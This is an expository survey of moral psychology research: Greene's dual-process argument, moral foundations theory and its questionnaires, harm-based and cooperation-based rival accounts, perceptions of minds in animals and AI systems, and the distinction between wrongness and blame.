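Berker's main objection is that the argument doesn't need the brain data. Researchers can discover which features affect people's judgments without a scanner, by comparing answers to different cases. The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that the difference between the cases is morally irrelevant, and this premise comes from moral reflection. A scan will not change the mind of anyone who rejects the premise, and those who accept it already have a reason to discount judgments that depend on the difference, whichever part of the brain produces them.

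Greene accepts that science cannot yield a moral conclusion without a moral premise. He replies that psychology can still reveal what influences people's judgments, which they often cannot tell by introspection. Almost everyone agrees that a defendant's race should not affect a sentence, for example, but finding out whether it does takes research. This is a good defense of psychology, but Greene largely concedes Berker's point about the brain scans.

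Greene has also narrowed the argument to the claim that personal force affects judgments about trolley cases, that it is morally irrelevant, and that these judgments are therefore somewhat unreliable. Dale and Gawronski accept this version but point out that little follows from it. People may be too sensitive to force in Footbridge or not sensitive enough to the harm in Switch, as Greene acknowledges. Trolley cases also do not show that the same emotional process produces other deontological judgments, such as that one should keep promises. Greene's own 2009 experiments raise a further difficulty, because they suggest that people object to force mainly when it is combined with using someone as a means, which many philosophers consider morally important.

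Greene uses a second argument to show that deontological judgments are the ones at fault. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic emotional responses work well for problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared people for, but people should rely on conscious reasoning for unfamiliar problems, such as climate change. Greene thinks utilitarian judgments come mainly from reasoning and deontological ones from automatic responses, so he concludes that utilitarian judgments deserve more trust on unfamiliar problems.

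Berker's complaint has less force here, because this argument does depend on facts about how people reach their judgments. But those facts are in doubt, because most people who end up with a utilitarian answer start with one, and thinking about reasons has made people more sensitive to moral norms. Dale and Gawronski conclude that results from the CNI model undermine the link between utilitarian judgment and reasoning that the argument relies on.

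Greene's notion of an unfamiliar problem is also very broad. Bammel (2024) explains in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind* that it includes almost every moral question on which people's intuitions disagree. But people have plenty of experience with lies and promises and still disagree about them, so disagreement is weak evidence that they lack experience. Even on a truly new problem, reasoning needs some values to start from. Someone can carefully work out which climate policy would save the most lives, but the calculation doesn't settle whether saving the most lives is all that matters.

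## Moral foundations theory and political disagreement

In trolley cases, people weigh lives against a duty not to harm. Many political disagreements concern other matters, such as whether children should learn to be loyal to their country or whether chastity is a virtue. Turiel's definition of morality excludes these matters because it covers only harm, justice and rights. In 2004, Haidt and his colleague Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory, which includes them. The foundations are basic kinds of moral concern, and the original list had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

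### The theory's four claims

The theory holds that evolution prepared people to have these concerns. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, call the foundations innate in the sense of "organized in advance of experience". They compare the foundations to a first draft that experience later edits, and expect people to inherit somewhat different drafts.

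A foundation makes some stories, rules and arguments more appealing to a child than others, but it is not itself a value. Culture shapes the values that develop from it. The Brahmins whom Shweder and colleagues interviewed in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. According to the theory, the purity foundation makes such a rule easy to learn, but children still have to learn it from the people around them.

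The theory also adopts Haidt's view that intuition comes first and reasoning usually follows. Finally, it holds that morality has many foundations and no single concern, such as justice, underlies them all. Psychologists who think all morality concerns harm reject this claim.

Evidence for one claim of moral foundations theory may not support the others. For example, if a survey shows that people care about purity as well as harm, morality probably involves more than one kind of concern, but people could have learned all of these concerns rather than being born with them.

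To choose the foundations, Haidt and Joseph compared lists of virtues from many cultures with evolutionary accounts of social life, and looked for matches. Fairness matched accounts of how animals come to trade favors, for example, and authority matched research on rank among primates. In 2013, the theorists published five criteria for a foundation:

- People often apply the concern when they judge behavior that does not affect them.
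- Violations provoke automatic feelings.
- The concern is widespread, though not necessarily universal.
- There is evidence of innate preparation, for instance in infants or other primates.
- An existing evolutionary theory explains why the concern was useful.

These criteria do not fix the number of foundations, and the theorists have always said that the list could change. When a critic finds a missing concern, the theorists can add it to the list, which makes the theory easy to improve but hard to refute.

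### The first questionnaire

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire of 2011, now known as MFQ-1. It has 30 questions in two parts. In one, people rate how relevant considerations are when they decide what is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others (fairness). In the other, they rate how much they agree with statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed (purity). An earlier version included the statements that it can never be right to kill a human being (care) and that the respondent, as a soldier, would obey an order they disagreed with (authority).

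People often misidentify what influences their moral judgments, so they may be wrong about which considerations matter to them. Graham and colleagues accept this and describe the relevance ratings as people's theories about their own judgments.

### Liberals and conservatives

In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) proposed that American liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations. On this view, justice makes up half of a liberal's morality but only a fifth of a conservative's. Moral foundations theorists call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three the "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

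Graham and colleagues tested the proposal in four studies. In one, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated the moral relevance of 15 considerations. The more conservative people were, the lower they rated care and fairness and the higher they rated loyalty, authority and purity. Differences in age, gender, education and income did not explain the pattern, which was similar in the United States, the United Kingdom and a mixed group from other countries. Another study found the same pattern in how much 2,212 Americans agreed with moral statements.

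The researchers also asked 8,193 people how much money they would want for secretly doing unpleasant things. They could choose amounts from nothing to a million dollars, or refuse at any price. Conservatives wanted more than liberals did for acts that violated the binding foundations, such as renouncing their citizenship. The results fit the prediction for care and fairness less well. Once the researchers accounted for religious attendance and other differences, conservatives were slightly more reluctant than liberals to do things like kicking a dog in the head. In the remaining study, the researchers counted words related to each foundation in sermons and again found differences between liberal and conservative churches.

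These differences are a matter of degree. People across the political spectrum rated care and fairness as highly relevant, and liberals did not dismiss the binding foundations. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) found that liberals and conservatives both exaggerate how far apart they are.

*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the differences between liberals and conservatives. It combined 89 samples totaling 33,804 participants, and also analyzed 192,870 people from YourMorals.org, the theorists' own website. The differences were larger on the website than elsewhere, perhaps because people interested in politics are more likely to visit it. They also varied between countries, and between Black and White respondents. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez) points out that most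 of the samples were American.

Part of the pattern may reflect which groups people have in mind when they answer. A question about loyalty or authority may remind people of soldiers and police officers, whom conservatives tend to like more than liberals do. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt (2018) tested this idea in two preregistered experiments with 958 people by varying the group the questions mentioned. Liberals and conservatives both endorsed the foundations more strongly when the questions concerned their own side. But conservatives still scored higher on the binding foundations when the questions specified a politically moderate group, so group loyalties do not explain the whole difference.

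A more serious problem is that the questionnaire may exaggerate differences in intuition. When political scientists asked people to compare concrete moral violations, people at opposite ends of the political spectrum gave similar answers. They differed much more over statements from the questionnaire. Liberals and conservatives may have much the same intuitions about particular acts but describe their moral principles differently. That would count against a theory that traces political disagreement to intuition.

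### Whether scores mean the same thing in different countries

Before comparing countries, researchers need to check the questionnaire's factor structure, meaning which answers tend to go together. If loyalty and purity are separate concerns, someone who agrees with one statement about loyalty should be more likely to agree with others about loyalty than with statements about purity.

Researchers also need measurement invariance, which means that scores have the same meaning in different groups. Take the statement that everyone should defend their country if called upon, and imagine two countries, North and South. In North, the average answer on a five-point scale depends on how much people value loyalty:

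answer = 1 + 0.8 × loyalty

South has compulsory military service, so people there agree more readily with the statement, however loyal they are:

answer = 2 + 0.8 × loyalty

A person with a loyalty of 2.5 would answer 3 in North and 4 in South. If the questionnaire has five other loyalty questions that work equally well in both countries, South's average loyalty score will be about 0.17 points too high. Statisticians call the first number in each formula the intercept and the second the loading. If the loading in South were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the question would hardly measure loyalty there. Researchers need similar loadings to compare how loyalty relates to, say, voting in different countries, and they also need similar intercepts to compare the countries' average scores.

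In a 2020 study, researchers gave students in 27 countries a 20-question version of MFQ-1. They first tried to fit the five foundations to the answers from nine of the countries. In all nine, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation and suggests that the answers did not reflect five separate concerns. The researchers then regrouped the questions to fit the data better, but the new model still failed in most of the last nine countries they tested. The questionnaire's short length and fixed question order may have contributed to these failures, though other questionnaires worked better with the same students.

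Doğruyol and colleagues reported a more favorable result in 2019. They tested the short version in 30 societies and found the same five foundations in WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) object to dividing the world into these two groups. Such broad groups can easily hide a country with an unusual pattern of answers, so this result does not cancel out the failures in individual countries.

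Some methodologists argued in 2025 that researchers often should not require invariance. If military service changes what loyalty means to people in South, their different answers may reveal something about loyalty there rather than a fault in the questionnaire. A questionnaire may also fail a strict test because of differences too small to affect a study's conclusions. These are good reasons not to discard a questionnaire whenever it fails, especially if its scores predict what they should within each country. But they do not justify ranking countries by average score, because people in South would still appear more loyal than they are.

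### The second questionnaire

Atari and colleagues developed a questionnaire, MFQ-2, using data from 25 populations. They wrote 116 statements, reduced them to 50 after trials in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and tested those 50 on 3,902 people in 19 other countries. The final version has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and respondents rate how well each one describes them.

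The researchers split fairness into equality and proportionality, so there are now six foundations. Equality concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality concerns rewards that match people's merit or contribution. A person can value both, for example by wanting smaller differences in income while still thinking that hard workers deserve more. The correlation between the two averaged 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

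The table gives a shortened example for each foundation. The third column shows how much further right people placed themselves on a ten-point political scale for each additional point on the foundation, with the other foundations held constant. The last column shows how many of the intercepts differed between countries. Atari and colleagues treat up to 25% as acceptable.

| Foundation | Example | Link with right-wing views | Intercepts that differed |
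|---|---|---|---|
| Care | We should all care for people in emotional pain | −0.25 | 5.3% |
| Equality | Equal incomes would reduce society's problems | −0.57 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | Harder workers should end up with more money | +0.30 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | Children should learn loyalty to their country | +0.24 | 24.6% |
| Authority | Obedience to parents is an important virtue | +0.55 | 16.7% |
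| Purity | Chastity is an important virtue | +0.13 | 39.5% |

Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality changes the earlier finding about fairness. People on the left care more about equality and people on the right care more about proportionality, so the two sides seem to disagree more about what fairness requires than about whether it matters.

Purity is the only foundation that fails the test, and countries also differ most on it. People in countries culturally further from the United States tended to score higher on all six foundations, but the correlation was 0.43 for purity and no more than 0.25 for any other. A gap in purity scores as large as the one between Egypt (4.2 out of 5 on average) and Ireland (2.5) probably reflects a real difference, but smaller gaps are hard to interpret.

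The new data also cast doubt on the division into individualizing and binding foundations. In the United States, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations another. In 16 of the 19 countries in the main study, all six formed a single cluster. The division may therefore describe American politics better than human morality in general.

### Foundations in political texts

Researchers also look for the foundations in what people write and say. In the sermon study, Graham and colleagues used a list of 295 words, and others have since developed longer lists and more complex tools. In *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, Stecker and Hopp (2025) applied six of these tools to 810 party manifestos from 29 countries. Three count words, two measure how similar a text is to a set of key words or to statements from the questionnaire,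 and one uses language models trained on social media posts that people had labeled.

Scores from different tools were mostly unrelated, even though all the manifestos were in English or translated into it. The main exception was the original word list and a direct extension of it. Stecker and Hopp then used 92 of the manifestos to test whether culturally conservative parties use different moral language from culturally liberal ones. Results from four tools showed a relationship for positive references to fairness and loyalty, but its direction varied by tool. A researcher could therefore have found support for the theory or evidence against it, depending on the tool.

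These results are evidence about the tools more than about the theory, since tools that disagree this much cannot all be measuring the same thing. But they make the sermon study weaker evidence than it first appeared, because its word list gave scores that had little in common with those from most of the other tools.

### Whether foundations produce ideology

People might become conservative because they have strong intuitions about loyalty and authority. Or they might become conservative for other reasons, such as their upbringing, and then adopt the moral views of their side. Haidt raised a similar possibility about people's views on abortion.

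Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, reasoned that if moral foundations cause ideology, they should be fairly stable and partly heritable, and changes in them should come before changes in political views. Using data from twins, they found that people's scores on the foundations changed considerably over time, and that these changes explained little of the change in their politics. They also found little evidence that the foundations were heritable.

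On the website of his book *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt replied that the first survey, from around 2008, had used a very short, improvised measure that was too poor to count as a measure of the foundations. The second survey, about two years later, used a better one. Poor measurement can make a stable trait look unstable. Suppose that people's concern for loyalty did not change, but only 40% of the variation in the first set of scores and 70% in the second reflected real differences between people. The correlation between the two sets would be √(0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.53, instead of 1. Haidt's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the conclusion about stability, but it is not evidence that the foundations are stable.

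Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, used two studies that surveyed the same people more than once, along with a nationally representative sample. Repeated surveys let researchers test whether people's politics predict their later foundation scores, given their earlier scores, and whether the foundations predict later politics in the same way. According to a summary from Penn State, where Hatemi works, political ideology predicted the foundations two or three times better than the foundations predicted ideology. Political attitudes were also more stable than the foundations.

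This is better evidence that politics shapes moral views than a single survey could provide, but Hatemi cautions that prediction does not prove causation. Also, if a survey measures ideology more accurately than the foundations, ideology will tend to look like the better predictor even if each influences the other equally. Defenders can also cite a 2012 study by Koleva and colleagues, in which foundation scores predicted people's views on divisive political issues even after the researchers accounted for ideology and religious attendance. That result suggests that the scores capture more than people's political labels, though it does not show which came first.

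Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi (2014) offer another explanation for the political differences. In their data, authoritarianism, a tendency to submit to established authorities and punish those who defy them, statistically accounted for conservatives' higher scores on the binding foundations. Weaker support for hierarchy between groups accounted for liberals' higher scores on care and fairness. But authoritarianism and the binding foundations are hard to tell apart and could partly be the same thing. In a later study by Atari and colleagues, a measure of right-wing authoritarianism correlated at 0.69 with authority and 0.73 with purity.

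Defenders of the theory can also distinguish the foundations, which are supposed to be innate starting points, from the questionnaire scores, which measure the moral views of adults after decades of influence from families, churches and political parties. Politics could therefore change people's scores even if innate differences had made some of them more receptive to conservative ideas. But this defense also weakens the original evidence for the theory, because if politics shapes the scores, a correlation between the two cannot show that innate foundations produce ideology. To test that claim, researchers would need to measure the foundations in children too young to have political views and follow them into adulthood.

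## Harm, minds and cooperation as rival accounts of the moral domain

Moral foundations theory treats loyalty, authority and purity as moral concerns in their own right. The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray think people condemn disloyal or impure acts because they believe such acts hurt someone. Other researchers explain morality by the benefits of cooperation, or by the obligations of particular relationships.

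### The harm template

When people read that a man "intentionally gished" a little girl, who then cried, more than 80% judge that he did something immoral, even though "gish" is not a word and they cannot know what he did. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, conclude that people are reacting to the structure of the act. In this theory, people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim, and the closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. People would strongly condemn a company boss who hit a two-year-old across the face but would hardly condemn a one-year-old who squashed an ant, because toddlers seem to plan little and ants seem to feel little.

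Schein and Gray argue that people see an act as truly immoral only if it breaks a norm, provokes a negative feeling and causes harm. A diner who spits in his own soup before eating it meets the first two conditions but hurts nobody, so by their account people don't see this as truly immoral.

Turiel also tied morality to harm. Schein and Gray add that people perceive harm intuitively, without having to reason about it. In one of their experiments, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 800 for lying and 850 for gossip. The times for classifying acts as immoral followed a similar order.

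According to the theory, judging an act wrong can also make people see harm in it. Schein and Gray call this dyadic completion. Someone who learns from her parents that an act is simply wrong may come to believe that it is dangerous, and then condemn it more.

Because harm depends on perception, people with the same template can disagree. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, hold that perceptions of harm everywhere involve intention, causation and suffering, but that culture shapes where people see them. The Brahmins who forbade a son to eat meat after his father's death believed that his vegetarian diet purified the dead man, and that his father's soul would suffer forever if the son ate chicken. Moral foundations theorists see this as a rule about purity, while Schein and Gray see it as a rule against hurting one's father.

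### How people perceive minds

The template requires one mind that can intend and another that can suffer. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) examined what kinds of mind people attribute to others, using 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one question, such as which is more capable of feeling pain.

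The 18 mental capacities in the surveys fell into two groups. Experience included hunger, pain, fear and joy, and agency included planning, memory and self-control. Respondents saw God, for instance, as having a lot of agency but little experience.

Gray and colleagues linked agency to moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and experience to moral patients, whom others can wrong. When respondents said which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they said which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. These figures are imprecise because there were only 13 characters, but the contrast is large.

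Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, argue that this method shows how people compare characters, not how they think mental capacities fit together. One person may rank a dog above a robot for joy, and another may rank it above a robot for pain. Neither has said that joy and pain are related. In four studies with 1,442 American adults, Weisman and colleagues instead asked about 40 capacities of the same character, such as a beetle or a robot, and looked at which ones people granted together. They found three groups:

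- Body included hunger, pain and fear.
- Heart included pride, guilt, self-restraint and telling right from wrong.
- Mind included seeing, remembering and working toward a goal.

When Weisman and colleagues compared characters as the 2007 study had, they found experience and agency again, so the number of dimensions depends partly on the method. It may also depend on the characters. In *Expanding the Mind Club*, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau used 40 humans, animals and other entities in three studies with 270 people, and a single dimension explained 82–84% of the variation. Even in the 2007 study, experience explained 88% and agency only 8%. Later cross-cultural work found that people generally distinguish bodily sensation from cognition, but that only some cultures treat emotion as a separate group.

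The difference matters for moral patients because "experience" combines bodily pain with feelings such as embarrassment. A study linking experience to moral concern cannot show whether people care more about a being's capacity for pain or its social emotions.

### Animals, fetuses and machines

According to Schein and Gray, both sides of the abortion debate agree that it is wrong to kill babies and acceptable to kill mindless cells. They disagree about which of these a ten-week-old fetus resembles more. Better knowledge of fetal development might therefore bring them closer to agreement. But people who agree about what a fetus feels can still disagree about how much a woman's right to decide should count.

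How people treat an animal can affect how much they think it can feel, as well as the other way around. Schein and Gray cite experiments in which people who had just eaten meat were more likely to deny that similar animals have minds. Simply classifying an animal as food had a similar effect. So a low estimate of an animal's capacity to suffer may partly be an excuse for eating it.

Robots make it easier to test cause and effect, because researchers can vary what participants believe about them. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, cite studies in which people were less willing to sacrifice a robot in a moral dilemma, and more willing to grant it rights, if they believed it could feel.

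Ladak and colleagues also asked 975 American adults to rate real AI systems alongside animals, people and objects. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 entities on scales from 0 to 100. On average, participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Jennie, a robot dog, scored highest of the 14 AI systems on experience but far below an ant. All the systems scored between a rock and an ant as moral patients. Ratings of moral agency varied more, and participants rated a self-driving Tesla about as highly as a chimpanzee.

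Perceived experience does not fully explain these ratings, since participants rated ChatGPT above a rock as a moral patient but no more able to feel. They may have objected to damaging something useful or expensive. In an earlier study that Ladak and colleagues describe, people placed AI and robots further from the center of their moral concern than apple trees, which few think can suffer.

Surveys that ask directly about consciousness give higher figures. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports a nationally representative survey in which one in five American adults in 2023 believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, and one in ten believed that ChatGPT was. TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'* reports a University of Waterloo survey in which two-thirds of 300 Americans thought such chatbots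 had at least some consciousness.

These results conflict less than they seem. Granting a chatbot "some degree" of consciousness is a weaker claim than calling it sentient, and a low average can hide a minority who attribute experience to chatbots. If 10% of people gave ChatGPT 50 points out of 100 for experience and everyone else gave it none, its average would be 5. The samples also differ. Ladak and colleagues recruited participants through the platform Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI than a representative sample did in 2024. Opinions may also have changed since these surveys, as chatbots have become more capable and common.

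None of this shows whether any AI system is conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) considers that question currently intractable because scientists have no generally accepted theory of consciousness, but argues that they can study why people perceive consciousness in AI and the consequences of that perception.

### Whether purity is a separate domain

People often see harm in impure acts, though they should be able to condemn such acts without seeing harm if purity is a moral concern of its own. In a 1993 study by Haidt and colleagues in Philadelphia and Brazil, 59% of adults named someone harmed by consensual incest, nearly as many as the 64% who thought it deserved punishment.

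Haidt suspected that people invent harms to justify their disgust. If they do so by reasoning, they should report more harm when they have time to think. Gray, Schein and Ward tested this in 2014 with supposedly harmless acts such as rubbing feces on a Bible. Participants who had to answer quickly saw more harm than those who had time to reflect. This is good evidence against slow rationalization, but it does not show that perceiving harm caused the moral judgment. Disgust could still have produced the judgment if judging an act wrong automatically makes people see harm, as Schein and Gray themselves believe.

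Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, found in three studies that perceived harm statistically accounted for much, and often all, of the link between disgust and condemnation. In Stanley and colleagues' study of the Julie and Mark story, by contrast, disgust predicted judgments of wrongness better than the perceived risk of harm did. The two teams asked about harm differently, and people may use "harmful" loosely for anything they condemn. Correlations between such ratings cannot show which reaction came first.

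Another approach is to test whether people judge impure acts by different rules than harmful ones. In 2011, Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported that intent matters less in judgments of impure acts. Participants judged it much worse to poison a coworker's coffee on purpose than by accident, but only slightly worse to rinse one's mouth with urine on purpose than by accident. Critics replied that the impure acts were also stranger and less serious, and that people usually did them to themselves.

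Kupfer and colleagues addressed these problems in 2020 with 14 pairs of everyday acts that affected other people. In one pair, someone about to leave a crowded elevator either farts or presses the buttons for every floor. The effect of intent did not differ significantly between the two kinds of act (p = 0.079). But simulations in Sweetman and McManus's *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent* showed that a study with so few scenarios had at most a 25% chance of detecting a small difference, however many people took part.

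In their 2026 replication, Sweetman and McManus expanded the set to 70 scenarios and tested 226 people. Acting on purpose rather than by accident raised ratings of wrongness by about 2.4 points for harmful acts and 1.9 for impure ones, on a seven-point scale. The difference between these two effects was small (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.41) and hardly changed when they accounted for how strange the acts seemed. They also found a significant difference when they reanalyzed Kupfer's data with a statistical model better suited to rating scales.

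This result is a problem for Schein and Gray's argument that intent matters less for impure acts because people see them as less harmful. Participants here rated the two kinds of act as equally harmful, yet intent still mattered less for the impure ones. It did matter a great deal for impure acts, however. Sweetman and McManus also point out that one system of moral judgment could give intent different weight in different cases, so the result does not establish a separate system for purity.

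In 2019, Joshua Rottman and Liane Young proposed that more harm makes an act worse, whereas even a trace of impurity is enough to make an act wrong and a larger amount adds little. Participants judged throwing a large rock at a farm animal to be worse than throwing a small one. But they judged pouring a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink to be about as wrong as pouring a drop.

Adetula, Forscher and colleagues, in *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, tested this claim with 783 people in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania. They first reanalyzed the American data, allowing for differences in how people respond and in how much the dose matters for each act. The result of one original study was no longer significant on its own, but the studies together still supported the claim. In the American data, a higher dose raised ratings of wrongness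 (from 0 to 100) by 7.7 points more for harmful acts than for impure ones, compared with 4.6 points more in the African samples. The African participants rated all the acts as more wrong than Americans had, which may have left less room for a higher dose to raise the ratings. The samples were urban, so the result may not hold in rural areas.

The effect of dose therefore seems to be real and not limited to Americans, but it does not show that purity is independent of harm. A large rock injures an animal more than a small one does, while a teaspoon of sterile urine hardly hurts the colleague more than a drop does. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need doses that increase perceived harm equally for both kinds of act.

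### What would count against the harm account

Schein and Gray say that their theory would be false if intuitive perceptions of harm had no causal link to intuitive judgments of immorality, once researchers had accounted for norms and feelings. This test is very easy to pass, and it cannot show which theory is better because moral foundations theorists also believe that harm makes acts seem wrong.

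A harder test would be to find acts that people quickly and consistently condemn without seeing any harm. Schein and Gray predict that such judgments are rare and take effort to maintain. They discuss a 2015 study in which Chinese participants rated not giving up a bus seat to an elderly person as more immoral than murdering that person. Schein and Gray suspect that the question measured politeness rather than morality. That is plausible, since hardly anyone can really believe that murder is less wrong. But critics need to know in advance which judgments will count as moral.

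The theory also allows a value, such as purity, to be a kind of victim. One of Shweder's Indian participants explained that a widow who eats forbidden food will "lose her sanctity". Schein and Gray interpret this as damage to her purity, which then causes her to suffer. If damage to purity counted as harm on its own, every impure act would be harmful by definition and no evidence could refute the theory. Researchers can avoid this by asking participants who would suffer and how, not only whether an act is harmful.

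In a reply on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto accuse Gray's team of switching between two theories. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) had claimed that "all morality is understood through the lens of harm". But later experiments tested whether harm is "central", which could be true even if people have other moral concerns. Haidt and his coauthors also criticize the evidence that liberals and conservatives judge alike. The samples had only 79 to 111 people, and the researchers counted moderates as conservatives, which would make a political difference harder to find.

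Schein and Gray make a similar complaint about moral foundations theory. If "purity" means a tendency to moralize sex and religion, it cannot explain why some people moralize sex. They add that a theory in which foundations may overlap and change with experience is hard to refute. Haidt and his coauthors answer that they never claimed the foundations were fully separate.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. When Schein and Gray asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named a harmful act. Haidt and his coauthors accept that harm is the most common moral concern, at least in Western cultures, and that people readily imagine victims for acts they condemn. The evidence supports these claims well, but it does not show that all moral judgment depends on perceived harm.

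### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry, a British researcher, argues that moral rules solve problems of cooperation. He uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to identify different kinds of cooperation. From these he predicts that people will regard seven kinds of behavior as good.

| Problem of cooperation | Behavior that people should value |
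|---|---|
| Relatives share genes | Helping family |
| People achieve more together than alone | Helping one's group |
| One person has to do a favor before the other returns it | Returning favors |
| A contest needs someone willing to take risks | Being brave |
| Fighting costs both sides more than giving way | Deferring to superiors |
| Several people claim something they could divide | Dividing it fairly |
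| Someone already holds what others want | Respecting property |

In 2019, Curry and colleagues tested this prediction using anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They looked for passages that showed whether people considered any of the seven behaviors good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered the behavior good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid of others. Even there, bravery had overridden respect for property, which was also valued.

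This is impressive evidence that people in very different societies value these behaviors. But the researchers searched only for the seven behaviors on their list, so they could not have discovered moral rules unrelated to cooperation. Purity is not on the list. Curry could explain a food taboo as a sign of loyalty to the group that observes it, but he would face the same danger as Schein and Gray, because with enough ingenuity one can find a cooperative purpose in almost any rule.

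### Relationship regulation

Tage Rai and Alan Fiske proposed in 2011 that people judge an act by whether it fits the relationship between those involved. They distinguish four moral motives. Unity means caring for members of a group as one's own, hierarchy means respecting rank, equality means keeping things even, and proportionality means matching rewards to contributions. A restaurant may charge its customers for what they eat, but a mother who billed her son for dinner would seem cold because charging him violates their relationship.

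On this view, even violence can seem morally right when a relationship calls for it, as when someone avenges a murdered brother. Schein and Gray reply that people who approve of violence often fail to see their enemies as able to suffer, or think the violence prevents greater harm. A clear test is whether making the victim seem less human increases approval of violence. It should if people approve because they do not see the victim's suffering, but someone who wants revenge may want the victim to feel and understand the punishment.

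In experiments in 2017, Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Graham found that dehumanizing victims made people more willing to harm them for practical gain, such as money, but not for moral reasons. This counts against the idea that blindness to suffering explains morally motivated violence. The finding does not rule out Schein and Gray's other explanation, since people may recognize a victim's pain and still believe that hurting him protects others.

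### Comparing foundations and cooperation

*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) compared questionnaires based on moral foundations theory and Curry's theory in a sample of 1,099 people in Türkiye. The six moral foundations fitted the answers well and explained more of the variation in the psychological measures used for comparison than Curry's questionnaire did. But Curry's questionnaire better predicted how generous and cooperative people were when real rewards were at stake.

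This result gives Curry's theory some support, but a questionnaire about cooperation has an advantage in predicting cooperation. A fairer test would also include behavior that moral foundations theory links to purity, such as keeping a religious fast. A questionnaire can also predict behavior well without showing why people regard that behavior as moral.

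## Blame for people and for machines

In Schein and Gray's harm template, an agent intentionally hurts a victim. But people also try to hurt someone and fail, or cause harm without intending to. Such cases show that judging an act wrong differs from blaming the person who did it.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two friends, Hal and Peter, who drink at a bar and then lose control of their cars on snowy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Their actions seem equally wrong, yet it seems absurd to fine Peter only $250 or to send Hal to prison for hitting a tree.

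### Wrongness and blame

Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who shoots his partner, either by accident or on purpose. Adding versions in which the partner survives makes four cases.

| | The partner dies | The partner is unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| The hunter aims at his partner | Murder | Attempted murder |
| The hunter aims at a bird | Accidental killing | Ordinary hunting |

Most people consider both intentions and results when they judge an act. They judge murder more harshly than attempted murder or accidental killing, but they still blame people for both. The weight they give to the result depends on the question they are asked.

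Cushman showed this with eight sets of stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class and may burn her partner's hand. Cushman separately varied whether Jenny believed she would cause a burn, whether she wanted to, and whether she did. Each of four questions went to 160 people. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Result |
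|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People therefore tend to judge attempted murder nearly as wrong as murder but blame the failed murderer less. They also somewhat blame someone who kills by accident, even if they think he did hardly anything wrong. The exact percentages depend on the stories used, and might change if every bad outcome in them were a death.

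Belief mattered more than desire. A host who serves a cake she believes is poisonous does wrong even if she doesn't want to hurt her guest, while a host who hopes the cake is poisonous but has no reason to think so seems to do little wrong.

The outcome affected judgments of punishment roughly as much as judgments of blame. This suggests that people weren't just using "blame" to mean "cause", as they do when they blame the rain for a canceled picnic, because "punishment" has no such meaning.

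### Moral luck

Philosophers speak of moral luck when our judgment of someone depends on something outside their control, such as whether a child happens to be playing in the snow. Cushman explains it by proposing two processes. In one, we start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, we start from an act and examine the agent's state of mind. Judgments of wrongness rely on the second process, while blame and punishment rely on both.

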